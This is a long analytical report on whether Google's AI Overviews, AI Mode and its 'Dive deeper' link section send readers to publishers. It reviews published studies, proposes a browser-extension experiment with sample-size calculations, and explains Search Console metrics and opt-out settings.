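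The 5% loss is not directly comparable with Agarwal and Sen's 40%, which applies only to searches that had an AI Overview. The 5% is an average over all visits from search, including those from countries without AI Overviews, from other search engines and from searches that never triggered one. If the whole loss came from American readers, their visits would have fallen by about 13%, but this is a rough estimate because Google also brought AI Overviews to other countries during 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that Wikipedia may differ from other publishers and that the volunteers in the experiment were relatively active web users.

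The estimate assumes that English and German traffic would have followed the same trend without AI Overviews, and only five months of data from before the launch are available to check this. If the two languages drifted apart for unrelated reasons, the effect remains statistically distinguishable from zero as long as the drift was no more than 40% of the largest such change before the launch. For French, the limit is 35%. A larger drift would make the result inconclusive. The estimate also depends on which language is used for comparison. Using Japanese articles, over a shorter period, gives an estimated fall of 16.5%, but the study considers Japanese readers a poorer match and treats this result only as support for the direction of the effect.

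Some sources, including *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), still cite an older figure from this study, a fall of about 15%. The study's October 2026 version replaces it with a loss about a third as large.

### Reddit, where AI Overviews seem to have helped

Some websites may gain from AI answers. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) studied Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion communities. Google's ordinary results include Reddit's "not safe for work" communities, which carry adult or otherwise explicit material, but Google bars AI Overviews from referring to them. These communities can therefore serve as a comparison group for the rest of Reddit.

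After AI Overviews arrived, daily comments in the ordinary communities rose 12.0% relative to the explicit ones, and the number of people commenting rose 12.4%. The gains came mainly from discussions of opinions, advice and personal experience rather than factual ones. This may be because people are content to get facts from a summary but want to hear from someone who has been through the same thing.

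Zhang and colleagues, however, measured comments rather than visits. A link in an AI Overview could bring in a few people keen to join a discussion while many casual readers stop coming. Reddit is also unusual because it has a data-sharing agreement with Google and is among the sites that AI Overviews cite most often, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out, so a typical publisher can't count on the same effect.

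When Google later introduced AI Mode, most of the gains in discussions of personal experience disappeared. A possible reason is that people can put their follow-up questions to AI Mode instead of to other people. Someone choosing a tent might have read an AI Overview and then asked on Reddit how the tent holds up in wind, but can now ask AI Mode. The loss fits Wang and colleagues' finding that AI Mode reduced clicks to Reddit, and it casts some doubt on the idea behind the Dive deeper section, that people will leave an AI conversation for a different angle on their topic. Zhang and colleagues' data can't show whether a more prominent link would have changed that.

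### Google's claim that clicks are stable and better

Google disputes that AI answers have harmed the web. In 2025 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said that the number of clicks to websites was stable and their quality had risen. Radsch notes that she published no data that outsiders could check. Google also told The Economist that it had seen no "dramatic decline" in outbound clicks but would not share its figures, according to 9to5Google.

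The claim about volume could still be true if people did enough additional searches to offset the lost clicks. At the rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, searches that show AI Overviews would have to increase by about 68% to keep total clicks the same (0.62 / 0.37 ≈ 1.68). Google has reported growth of over 10% for such searches, which is only a small part of the increase needed.

Agarwal and Sen also found no sign that AI Overviews made people search more during the two weeks. New habits could take longer to form, and Google's total includes searches without AI Overviews, which may have grown for other reasons. So Google could be right that the total is steady while publishers get fewer visits than they would have without AI Overviews.

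The claim about quality is easier to test. Reid has argued that AI Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page and leaves almost at once. If so, the extra visits that websites get when AI Overviews are hidden should be low-quality and lower the average quality of visits.

Agarwal and Sen's revised paper found that visits were similar with and without AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal. In both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab ended with a return to Google, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction. Time on the site did not differ measurably either.

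Without AI Overviews there were 0.62 clicks per search, of which 0.25 were extra. If all the extra visits had ended within ten seconds, the share of such short visits in that group would have been about 51%, not 18%. The strong form of Google's claim is therefore very hard to reconcile with the data. A milder form is harder to exclude, because if 25% of the extra visits had ended that quickly, the share would have risen only to about 21%, which a study of this size could miss.

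Google may also define quality differently. Agarwal and Sen could not see whether visitors bought anything or subscribed, and time on a page is a crude substitute for either. Sen told Seufert that Google and the researchers might be talking about different things, and that Google could be using a larger sample or looking at particular groups of users.

The experiment also can't show whether people who click a link inside an AI Overview are better visitors than those who click an ordinary result. Clicks inside AI Overviews made up only 7% or 8% of the total, too few for a reliable comparison. Agarwal and Sen studied the visits that AI Overviews take away, and their results give publishers little reason to believe those visits were worthless.

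Google also defends AI answers by saying that people like them, but the experiment offers little support for this. Participants with and without AI Overviews gave almost identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Radsch concludes that users gain nothing measurable in return for publishers' losses. Agarwal is more cautious. He told Seufert that participants answered the survey after two weeks and may have forgotten small conveniences, such as saving a few seconds on a search.

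## How to test whether the section brings readers back

A test has to find out whether people make more outbound clicks in total when Google shows the Dive deeper section than when it doesn't. Counting clicks on the section alone can't show whether it sends more readers to publishers, because someone who opens an article at the bottom of an answer might otherwise have clicked an inline link further up. One publisher would then gain a visit that another lost, and total visits to publishers would stay the same.

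| Clicks per 100 AI Mode searches | Other links | Dive deeper section | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section hidden | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Section shown, all its clicks come from other links | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| Section shown, half its clicks are new | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| Section shown, all its clicks are new | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The first row uses the rate that Agarwal and Sen measured in AI Mode before the section existed. The other figures are invented. In each of the last three rows, Google could truthfully announce that the section gets four clicks per 100 searches, but publishers' net gain would be zero, two or four clicks.

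A search of news coverage in early December 2026 found no measurements of the section since its launch, though Google or a publisher may have unreleased figures. Keverenge gave no click figures in her launch report. Abu-Fadel noted in October that Google had provided no click figures for the new link placements and no timetable for completing its tests.

The closest thing to a test of "Dive deeper" is an experiment described in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026), in which a single site opted out of Google's AI features to estimate how many clicks it had been getting from them. The article appeared two weeks before the first reports of "Dive deeper", and its estimate combines AI Overviews with AI Mode. Clicks on the site's ordinary listings may also have risen after it opted out. If they did, the site would have received some of the 21% anyway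 through those listings.

### What Google has said about its own tests

Google came closest to answering the question in August 2024, when it was testing links within the text of AI Overviews. It reported "early, positive results" and said the links were "driving higher traffic to publisher sites". It did not publish the size of the increase, the number of searches or the length of the test. It also did not say whether "traffic" meant all outbound clicks or only those from the AI Overview.

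Google presumably compared AI Overviews with and without the new links. A design can increase clicks in that comparison and still send publishers far fewer than they would get with no AI Overview. If total clicks had risen from 37 to 38 per 100 searches, for example, Google could correctly have reported higher traffic, even though the same searches produce about 62 clicks without an AI Overview.

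Later statements were no more specific. In May 2025 Google executives called clicks from AI search "more highly qualified", but when someone asked for supporting data, a representative said there was "no data to share", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More AI Search Links, Still No Click Data For SEOs*. Three months later Reid wrote that websites have more chances of being seen and clicked when people search more and see more links. That may be true, but people can ignore extra links. She also argued, again without figures, that people get an overview from an AI answer and then click to learn more, favouring in-depth reviews and original analysis. Dive deeper is based on much the same idea.

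The May 2026 claim about subscription labels lacks a number and covers only the labeled links. Budaraju wrote that people were more likely to click links with the label, but if a subscriber picks their own newspaper over another outlet in the same answer, the label looks effective even though publishers as a whole gain no visit.

Google evidently records the clicks. According to PPC Land, when Google added inline links to AI Mode in 2025, it trained its models on users' click behaviour to find when people want more information or a source. Schwartz pointed out that clicks are also the number one metric in Google's advertising business. A technical obstacle is therefore unlikely to explain the missing data.

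### How often people click cited links

The best-known outside figure comes from the Pew Research Center, where Chapekis and colleagues tracked the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. The panel was recruited by postal address to represent the population, so it is less skewed than a group of online volunteers. Of the 900 adults, 647 visited Google search pages, for a total of 91,121 visits.

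The researchers had the addresses of the pages people visited, but not the search pages as people had seen them. On 10 and 11 April they ran the searches again, saved the results and noted up to three sources cited in each AI Overview. They then looked at what each person had done next:

- People clicked a source cited in the AI Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.
- They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, against 15% without.
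- They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an AI Overview, against 16% without.

About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview, so the 1% corresponds to between 120 and 160 clicks. That is enough to show that such clicks were rare, but far too few to compare link designs.

The method could also undercount or overcount clicks on the AI Overview. It didn't count clicks on a fourth source or on a source that had disappeared by April. The researchers identified clicks by matching addresses, so when a page was both a cited source and an ordinary result, they couldn't tell which link the person had used. Such overlap is common. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found in spring 2026 that about 70% of the domains cited in AI Overviews also appeared on the first page of results.

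Google attributed the Pew findings to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The objection has some merit for the comparison between 8% and 15%, because Google decides which searches get an AI Overview. Chapekis and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for query length and form, but they make no causal claim. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison.

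In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, cited links brought about 0.026 clicks per search (7% of 0.37), and AI Overviews reduced clicks to publishers by 0.25 per search. To make up that loss, cited links would have to bring 0.276 clicks per search, about eleven times as many, even if every additional click were new. If half of the additional clicks would otherwise have gone to other links, cited links would need 0.50 more clicks per search, for a total of 0.526, about twenty times the original figure. None of the redesigns Google has described comes with evidence of an increase close to this size.

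### Why AI Mode may differ

By the same calculation, clicks would have to rise much less in AI Mode. It has no list of ordinary results under the answer, so links in and around the answer already produce nearly all the outbound clicks. Agarwal and Sen found 0.36 clicks per search there, against 0.53 on the ordinary page, so clicks would have to rise by about 47%, rather than elevenfold, to match the ordinary page. However, the 0.36 figure is an unreliable baseline because so many people left the AI Mode group.

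Dive deeper would probably not produce the entire increase alone, because that would take 17 additional clicks per 100 searches. If Google shows the section in half of all answers and 40% of the people who get it scroll far enough to see it (both shares are guesses), people would see it in 20 of every 100 searches. Seventeen of those 20 would have to lead to an additional click. If every answer had the section and everybody reached it, about one in six would be enough.

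AI Mode has no list of results, which also changes where the section's clicks can come from. A more prominent cited link competes with about ten results on an ordinary search page, but in AI Mode it competes with inline links and the follow-up question box. The best case for publishers is that someone opens an article instead of asking Google another question, because that adds an outbound click. But readers may more often ask another question, since typing one takes little effort and keeps the conversation going.

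An experiment at The Washington Post shows how these choices can work on a different site. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's archive in October and early November 2024. A random 10,922 got an AI answer, with links to up to five source articles, above the usual results. The rest got only the usual results.

| What readers did after a search | Change with the AI answer |
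|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | Down 21 percentage points |
| Clicked an article cited in the answer | Up 14 points |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | Down 5 points |
| Searched again without opening an article | Up 11 points |

Clicks on cited articles offset two thirds of the clicks lost from ordinary results, compared with roughly a tenth in Google's AI Overviews. People evidently click links in AI answers in some settings. But these readers had already chosen to visit a newspaper, and may have wanted an article more than an answer. The experiment also introduced the answer and its links together, so it didn't measure the effect of the links alone. Lee and colleagues recommend experiments that vary the answer and the placement of its citations separately.

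Their results also suggest that a test of Dive deeper should count clicks per reader as well as per search. Article reading fell by 18% per search, but readers searched 29% more often, so each read about 6% more articles (1.29 × 0.82 ≈ 1.06). An analyst who looked only at clicks per search would have reported a loss when the newspaper had a small gain. Lee and colleagues caution that a service such as Google may keep the extra searches, because readers ask follow-up questions there rather than on a publisher's site.

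### An experiment that outsiders could run

Researchers can hide the section with a browser extension, without Google's cooperation. Agarwal and Sen built theirs on Webmunk, an open-source tool for studying online behaviour. It can alter pages as they load, and in AI Mode it logged every scroll and click as well as the questions people typed. Researchers could also start from *SearchLog* (2026), an extension for laboratory studies that records searches, actions on the page and the text of AI summaries, but they would have to add the ability to hide the section.

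A suitable experiment could go as follows:

1. Recruit people who already use AI Mode on a computer, and have all of them install the same extension. For the first two weeks it only records.
2. Assign each person at random to one of two groups. One group continues to see the Dive deeper section and the extension hides it from the other.
3. In both groups, record every answer for which Google produced the section, including the ones where the extension then hid it.
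4. Record each outbound click together with the position of the link on the page. Addresses alone would bring back the Pew study's problem with pages that appear twice.
5. Record whether the person scrolled to the place where the section was, or would have been.
6. Compare total outbound clicks, per search and per person, between the two groups.

Total outbound clicks should include those people make later from ordinary Google results. If someone reads an article from the section and then skips a search that would have led to another publisher, the total should reflect that publisher's lost click. Clicks on links that open another Google page don't count, even if the links look like links to articles.

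Assigning people rather than individual searches is the better choice, although it requires a larger experiment because the same person can't be in both groups. Someone who finds a good article in the section on Monday may scroll down to look for the section again on Tuesday. If the extension showed the section for some of that person's searches and hid it for others, Monday's experience would also affect the searches where the section was hidden, and the comparison would miss part of the change in habits that Google hopes for.

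The scroll record helps explain a disappointing result. The section's overall effect equals the share of searches in which people reach it, times its effect when they do. If people reach it in 30% of searches and it adds 3 clicks per 100 viewings, the gain is 0.9 clicks per 100 searches. The gain is the same if they reach it in 90% of searches and it adds 1 click per 100 viewings. In the first case, Google could help publishers by moving the section up, while in the second, Google would need better articles or descriptions.

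Researchers have to log how far people scroll in both groups. People who read to the end of an answer are probably more interested in the topic than those who stop after a sentence, and they may click more even without the section. Comparing scrollers who saw the section with everyone else would therefore attribute to the section clicks that came from greater interest. The fair comparison is with people who scrolled just as far but weren't shown the section. This comparison is most reliable for the first few searches, since people may start scrolling more once they have learned to expect the section.

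### How many people it would take

A common rule of thumb gives the number of searches needed in each group:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual share of searches with at least one outbound click, and d is the smallest change in that share the test should be able to detect. The 16 comes from the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d.

For AI Mode, p = 0.20 is a reasonable starting point, close to what Wang and colleagues' experiment implies. Detecting a change from 20% to 21% requires 16 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.01² = 25,600 searches in each group.

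That would be enough if every search came from a different person. But some people click a lot and others hardly ever, so many searches by one person carry less information than the same number by different people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of searches per person and r is the correlation between searches by the same person. The 770 people in the two main groups of Agarwal and Sen's experiment made 68,089 searches in two weeks, according to PPC Land, or about 88 each. If we assume r is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 87 × 0.1 = 9.7, and each group needs about 248,000 searches, or roughly 2,800 people.

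| Smallest change to detect | Searches per group, if all independent | People per group, r = 0.1 | People per group, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 25,600 | 2,800 | 5,400 |
| 2 points | 6,400 | 700 | 1,300 |
| 3 points | 2,800 | 310 | 590 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 110 | 210 |

The last column may be more realistic, because panel members in the Pew data differed so much in how readily they clicked that the correlation is roughly 0.2. The bottom row is fairly close to the figure in Agarwal and Sen's registration, where they calculated from pilots and simulations that they would need about 125 people per group to detect a five-point change.

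The formula is for a yes-or-no outcome, whether a search led to any outbound click. Total clicks are a better measure of what publishers gain, because the section might lead someone to open two articles instead of one, but they also vary more. If clicks per search average 0.36 and have a variance of about the same size, detecting one additional click per 100 searches takes more than twice as many people.

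Running the experiment for longer barely reduces the number of people needed, because the extra searches come from the same people with the same habits. With 176 searches per person instead of 88, each group still needs about 2,700 people at r = 0.1. For the same reason, the requirement would rise only to about 3,700 if each person's searches produced just 20 answers with the section.

The initial two weeks of recording help much more. Researchers can use them to see who clicks often and adjust for those differences before comparing the groups. If people's habits stayed perfectly stable, the required group size would fall from 2,800 to about 500. If the correlation between people's click rates in the two periods were only 0.7, it would fall to about 1,400.

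Without that adjustment, the test would need two groups of 2,800 people, more than five times as many as in Agarwal and Sen's whole study. Fewer than a third of the people who started that study's screening survey took part. At that rate, almost 20,000 people would have to start the survey, and requiring participants to already use AI Mode would exclude many more. A university team could run a test that detects a change of two or three points, but detecting a one-point change would be expensive.

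Google could run this test far more easily by withholding the section from a small random share of users. It wouldn't need an extension or paid volunteers, and it could include phones, where answers take more scrolling and a desktop extension can't measure anything. For the results to be useful to publishers, Google would have to publish total outbound clicks in both groups, not just clicks on the section.

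### Novelty, dropout and unequal searches

People often click on something because it is new, so a short test can overstate the section's lasting effect. If the section adds four clicks per 100 searches in a participant's first week and the effect halves every week after that, a two-week test would show an average gain of three clicks, but the gain in the fourth week would be only half a click. A short test can also understate the effect, since people who are used to stopping at the end of the answer may need time to discover the section below it. Running the test for more weeks does little to reduce the number of participants needed, but it is the only way to see which of these happens. Researchers should report the effect for each week separately and restart the week count if Google changes the design.

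Dropout can make the section appear to increase clicks when it has no effect. Suppose half the participants click after 30% of searches and the other half after 10%, for an average of 20%. The section doesn't change how often anyone clicks, but a fifth of the less frequent clickers who see it find it irritating and uninstall the extension. The remaining participants in that group average 21.1%, so the experiment shows a false gain of about one percentage point.

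Participants are less likely to quit because of their assigned group here than in the field experiments, which forced people into AI Mode. They would be using a product they had chosen, and few would notice a missing block at the bottom. Researchers should still compare how many people leave each group and how often those people had clicked during the first two weeks. If these figures differ between the groups, the margin of error should be wider than the formula gives.

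The easiest mistake is to compare answers that have the section with answers that don't, without assigning it at random. Google chooses where to show its AI features, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found AI Overviews on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of others. Nobody has published such figures for Dive deeper, but it presumably appears more often on topics with many articles to recommend, and people may be readier to click on those topics anyway.

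A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose people exploring a topic make 1,000 searches and click 30% of the time, while people looking for a quick fact make 1,000 searches and click 10% of the time. Google shows the section on 80% of the exploratory searches and 20% of the quick-fact searches, and the section doesn't change whether anyone clicks.

| | Exploring a topic | Quick fact | Searches with a click |
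|---|---|---|---|
| Section shown | 800 searches, 240 with a click | 200 searches, 20 with a click | 26% |
| Section not shown | 200 searches, 60 with a click | 800 searches, 80 with a click | 14% |

The section appears to add 12 percentage points although it adds nothing. Adjusting for the wording of the search, as Chapekis and colleagues did for AI Overviews, would remove some of the error but not all of it, because two people can type the same words and want different things. In the experiment, the extension records when Google produces the section, even when the extension hides it, so researchers can compare the same kinds of search in both groups.

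## What a site owner can measure and control

To appear in the Dive deeper section, a publisher's article must first meet the requirements for AI answers in general. According to Google's guide for website owners, the page must be in the search index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the line or two of text under a link. In *AI features and your website*, an earlier version of the guide, Google wrote that there were "no additional technical requirements".

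Google (2025) explains that for a page to be eligible for a link, Google's crawler, Googlebot, must be able to reach it, and the page must load without an error and have content Google can index. Most established sites already meet these conditions. A less obvious obstacle is that the systems of the company that hosts the site or delivers its pages can block Googlebot, even if the site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go, allows it. Meeting all these conditions doesn't guarantee a link.

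None of these requirements is specific to Dive deeper. The earlier guide covered only a "supporting link", which might not include further reading. The current wording covers appearing in Google's generative AI features, so it should apply to Dive deeper too. In November 2026, Google also published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which explains how it chooses pages to link to in AI Overviews and AI Mode and what a site can do if Google misattributes its content. Google's summary of the document doesn't mention Dive deeper. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, called Google's document "chock-full" of information on link selection, so it is the first place for an owner to look for more detail.

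### Controlling the text and the thumbnail

Owners can limit what Google displays from a page with a few settings in the page's code:

- "max-snippet" limits the number of characters of preview text.
- "data-nosnippet" keeps a marked passage out of previews.
- "nosnippet" removes the preview text altogether.
- "noindex" removes the page from Google Search.

Google says that all four also work in its AI formats, and that stricter settings will limit how it features the content there. But they also affect ordinary results, and PinMeTo's *Google details how to control content in AI search* describes using them to avoid AI answers as "going partly dark in classic search too".

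Google requires a page to be eligible for a snippet to appear in AI Mode, so a page with "nosnippet", the strictest snippet setting, can't appear there, and presumably can't appear in Dive deeper either. The page keeps its link in ordinary results but loses the text that might persuade someone to click.

Marking a single passage has a smaller downside, but it may not achieve much. If a newspaper used "data-nosnippet" on the sentence giving Anthropic's opening share price, Google could still give readers the price from another newspaper, which might then get the link. The setting is more useful for material that nobody else has, such as the best quotation in an exclusive interview.

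The relevant setting for thumbnails is probably "max-image-preview", which lets a site owner request no image preview, a standard one or a large one. Android Authority, which published Keverenge's report on the section, requests large previews. Google didn't include this setting among the four it listed for AI formats, so its effect on Dive deeper is uncertain. An owner whose articles already appear there could test it by changing the setting on a few of them and checking the thumbnails after Google crawls the pages again. Requesting no image would probably also remove the picture from ordinary results.

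### What Search Console reports

Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, shows how often a site appears in search and how many clicks it gets. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* reported in June 2025 that Google had started including AI Mode in the totals, but owners couldn't view AI Mode data separately.

A year later, Google announced a separate report in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). The report listed a site's impressions (how many times Google showed a link to it) by page, country, device and date. Only some sites had the report at first. By August it had reached many more, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*, though Google hides it from sites with too few AI impressions.

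Google added click data to Search Console on 1 December 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, reports that sites worldwide are getting data on how many clicks they receive from Google's AI features and their click-through rate. Owners can also see the topics people searched for. Google groups searches into topics because so many are unique that listing them individually could compromise people's privacy.

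An owner still can't tell how many clicks came from Dive deeper. The report combines AI Overviews with AI Mode and doesn't show where in an answer a link appeared, so a click on a thumbnail at the bottom of an AI Mode answer looks the same as a click on an inline link or on a source in an AI Overview.

*Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) describes a similar problem with Top Stories, a row of news headlines that can appear inside an AI Overview. Google doesn't say in its help pages whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. Wilson-Beales suggests choosing ten stories with strong AI click-through rates, searching for their topics while they are current, and saving screenshots that show where the links appear. A publisher could do the same for Dive deeper. This wouldn't identify which clicks came from the section, but the publisher could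 see whether its articles appear there often enough to matter.

Other software can't yet collect the AI figures through the Search Console API, so site owners have to read or export them by hand.

### Higher click-through rates for half of sites

Google released a favourable statistic with the new data. According to Loew, half of the sites that get daily impressions in AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. This compares rates per link shown and doesn't measure how many clicks the same sites would have had if Google hadn't shown an AI answer, which was the comparison in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. It also counts a small blog and a national newspaper equally.

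Early checks by others were less favourable. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* that, across ten sites, the click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half that of web search. Wilson-Beales found lower rates in AI features on most of the sites he checked, and on the typical site, AI features supplied only a minority of web clicks. Neither sample represents the whole web, as Wilson-Beales says of his own, so these results don't refute Google's claim, but they show that an owner can't assume their site is among those that do better.

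Loew also said AI features send "billions" of clicks every week. Reid had said in 2025 that Search as a whole sends billions every day. With numbers this vague, AI features could account for anything from a few percent of Google's outbound clicks to more than half.

### Why impressions can rise without more visits

Google can record an impression for a link that the user never sees. Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* explains that a link generally counts once it is on the current page of results, even if the user never scrolls to it, as long as no click is needed to reveal it. AI Overviews are an exception: a link there must come into view to count. For AI Mode, however, Google said in June 2025 that "standard impression rules apply".

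Google hasn't said which rule it uses to count impressions for Dive deeper, which appears at the bottom of the answer. If it applies the standard rule, an article there gets an impression even when the reader stops after the answer's first sentence. If it treats the section as a carousel, the reader may have to scroll to the article within the section before it gets an impression.

Follow-up questions can increase impressions too. Google treats each one as a new search, so one person who asks three questions and gets a link to the same site each time produces three impressions, even if they never click through to the site.

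Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* explains that two links to the same site in one AI result count as a single impression in the report's chart. If a newspaper already has an inline link in the result and Dive deeper adds another of its articles, the chart still counts one impression. The table of individual pages counts the articles separately, so it can show a gain that the chart doesn't.

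The following invented figures show how a publisher could misread the report after Google adds the section to more answers:

| | October | December |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions in AI features | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Clicks from AI features | 100 | 120 |
| Click-through rate in AI features | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Clicks from ordinary results | 900 | 860 |
| All clicks from Google Search | 1,000 | 980 |

Impressions rose by 50% and AI clicks by 20%, but the publisher had 2% fewer visits from Google. The lower AI click-through rate doesn't explain that drop, since AI clicks went up. The most important number is the total in the last row, which an owner can find in Search Console's main performance report. That total already includes the 120 AI clicks, so adding them to it would count them twice.

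Wilson-Beales saw part of this pattern in real data. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site he checked, while click-through rates fell on most of them.

Subtracting AI impressions from the total to find ordinary impressions can also mislead. According to TechWyse's *Google’s John Mueller Clarifies How Impressions Are Counted*, Google counts only one impression when a page appears both in an AI Overview and as an ordinary result on the same results page. If that happens 1,000 times, the total and the AI figure can both be 1,000, so subtraction would leave no ordinary impressions even though Google showed the ordinary link every time.

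Search Console's average position needs similar caution. All links in an AI Overview share one position, but Search Engine Land reports that each component of an AI Mode answer has its own. If a site has 1,000 impressions at an average position of 3 and gains 500 at position 9 from links low in AI Mode answers, its average worsens from 3 to 5. The owner might mistake the effect of these extra links for a demotion by Google.

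Google's core updates, which are broad changes to how it ranks pages, also make comparisons harder. According to Schwartz (2026) in *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report*, Google completed one in November and announced another for December. A change in clicks around the launch of Dive deeper could easily come from one of these updates.

### How the opt-out control works

Site owners can now opt their pages out of Google's AI answers without leaving ordinary search. Google announced the control in June 2026 in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, after working with Britain's competition regulator. Engadget reported in *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* that Google planned to test it first with a small group of British sites. Shepard (2026) reports in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* that the control became available worldwide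 in August.

Site owners can exclude their sites from Google's AI search features in Search Console's settings, under "Search generative AI". Sites are included by default. Google does not link to excluded sites in AI Overviews, AI Mode or AI Overviews in Discover, or use their pages to compose the answers. Google's *Search generative AI control* says that the change normally takes one or two days. The answers can still include material from other sites, which may be very similar to the excluded material.

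An owner can exclude part of a site. In Search Console, owners can register a whole domain, a subdomain or a folder as a "property", and each property inherits its setting from the one above unless its owner changes it. A newspaper, for example, could exclude its recipes and leave its news in. "https://www.example.com/" and "https://example.com/" are separate properties, and neither inherits from the other. Excluding everything requires changing the setting for the whole domain and checking that no property below it has a different one.

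The control doesn't let a publisher receive Dive deeper links while keeping its articles out of the answer. A low "max-snippet" limit may be the closest compromise, since the page stays eligible for links but Google has less text to show. Google hasn't said whether a low limit would make a Dive deeper link less likely.

| Setting | Ordinary results | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Low "max-snippet" limit | Shorter preview text | Less of the content featured |
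| "nosnippet" | Link without preview text | Page not eligible |
| Opt-out control | Not a ranking signal, according to Google | No links, and no use in answers |
| "noindex" | Page removed | Page removed |
| Google-Extended | Page stays | Limits AI training only |

Google-Extended, in the last row, is a separate setting for site owners who don't want Google to train its AI models on their content. The opt-out control has no effect on training, so a publisher who objects to both uses needs both settings. Even then, Google may use the pages for other purposes in Search, such as understanding the language people use in their queries.

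Google says that it doesn't use the opt-out as a signal for ranking or including pages elsewhere in Search, but a site's clicks could change even if its rank doesn't. Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now* noted in August that Google's help page didn't explain what happens to a traditional feature shown inside an AI one. A newspaper that opts out might therefore lose its headlines in a Top Stories box that appears inside an AI Overview.

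### One site that opted out

Shepard, who writes a newsletter about search marketing, tried the control on his own site for 28 days. The site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about a tenth of its total. These fell to zero within an hour after he opted out and came back almost as quickly when he opted in again. In his example search, the site still ranked first in the ordinary results.

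Google wasn't reporting AI clicks at the time, so Shepard estimated them by comparing the site's total clicks when it was in AI features with its total when it was out. He estimated an AI click-through rate of 0.9%, with a reasonable range of 0.7% to 1.1%. The site's overall rate was about 0.4%, so AI features could supply about 21% of the clicks from a tenth of the impressions. Across the range of AI click-through rates, that share would be between about 16% and 26%.

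He also found that ordinary listings got about 2.3% more clicks per impression when the site appeared in AI features. The effect was strongest for the pages that appeared there most. He thinks this is because people trust a site more when they see it twice. Adding this lift brings the total contribution of AI features to about 23%.

The lift is the weaker of the two findings because the site is small. Its figures imply roughly 20 to 40 clicks a day from Google, including 5 to 9 from AI features. Over 28 days, the lift would be 10 or 20 extra clicks on ordinary listings, while chance alone would typically move the total for those listings by 20 to 30. Shepard calls the lift significant but gives no click counts or margin of error for it. The 21% figure is more reliable because it represents well over 100 clicks in the same period.

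When one period is compared with another, any change in ranking, demand or season during those weeks would also affect the estimate. Shepard warns that visibility in AI answers varies widely and that he had worked to make his site attractive for AI citations. His AI click-through rate was more than double the site's overall rate, whereas Southern's ten-site check found the reverse.

### When opting out would break even

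Under Shepard's estimate, a site that gets 1,000 clicks from Google would get 210 of them from AI features. Opting out puts those 210 at risk. If the site lost all of them, its other 790 clicks would have to rise by about 27% for it to break even.

For any site, the required increase is s/(1 − s), where s is the share of its Google clicks that come from AI features:

| Share of Google clicks from AI features | Rise needed in other clicks |
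|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 21% | 27% |
| 30% | 43% |

A site owner can now get the share from Search Console instead of estimating it. Wilson-Beales describes these clicks as traffic exposed, because some readers may come through ordinary results instead. If half of the 210 clicks came that way, the site would lose the other 105, or 10.5% of its Google traffic. If Google supplied 40% of the site's visits, that would be about 4% of all visits.

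A rise of 27% looks unlikely for most sites. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, clicks rose because the AI Overview disappeared. When one site opts out, the AI Overview stays above the site's ordinary listing and draws on other sites. AI Mode has no ordinary listings, so a reader who would have clicked the site's link has to search again elsewhere or go to the site directly. To break even on clicks, the site would have to recover or replace every lost reader. If Shepard's lift is real, the 790 would fall to about 772.

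But clicks aren't worth the same to every publisher. If a visitor from an AI answer brings in half as much revenue as one from an ordinary result, the 210 clicks are worth 105 ordinary ones, and the other clicks need to rise by only 13%. A publisher can check this by comparing subscriptions or sales before and after opting out, although ordinary visitor statistics may not show who came from an AI answer.

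Because the control works on individual folders, a larger publisher can run a better test than Shepard's by choosing two sections with similar readers and past traffic, excluding one, and comparing their clicks for several weeks. If clicks fell by 18% in the excluded section and by 5% in the other, the calculation used in the Wikipedia study would attribute a loss of about 14% of the section's clicks to opting out (0.82 / 0.95 ≈ 0.86). A core update or a quiet season would be less of a problem, provided it affected both sections equally. The publisher should also check whether Google's AI answers started citing the included section instead of the excluded one, because the comparison would then overstate the loss to the whole site.

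## How links compare with opt-outs, payment and other remedies

The case for links as a remedy rests on four claims, and links fail as a remedy if any one of them is false:

1. People who have read an AI answer want to read further.
2. They will click a link if it is visible enough.
3. Those clicks are additional, so publishers would not have received them anyway.
4. The extra visits are worth enough to help pay for the articles.

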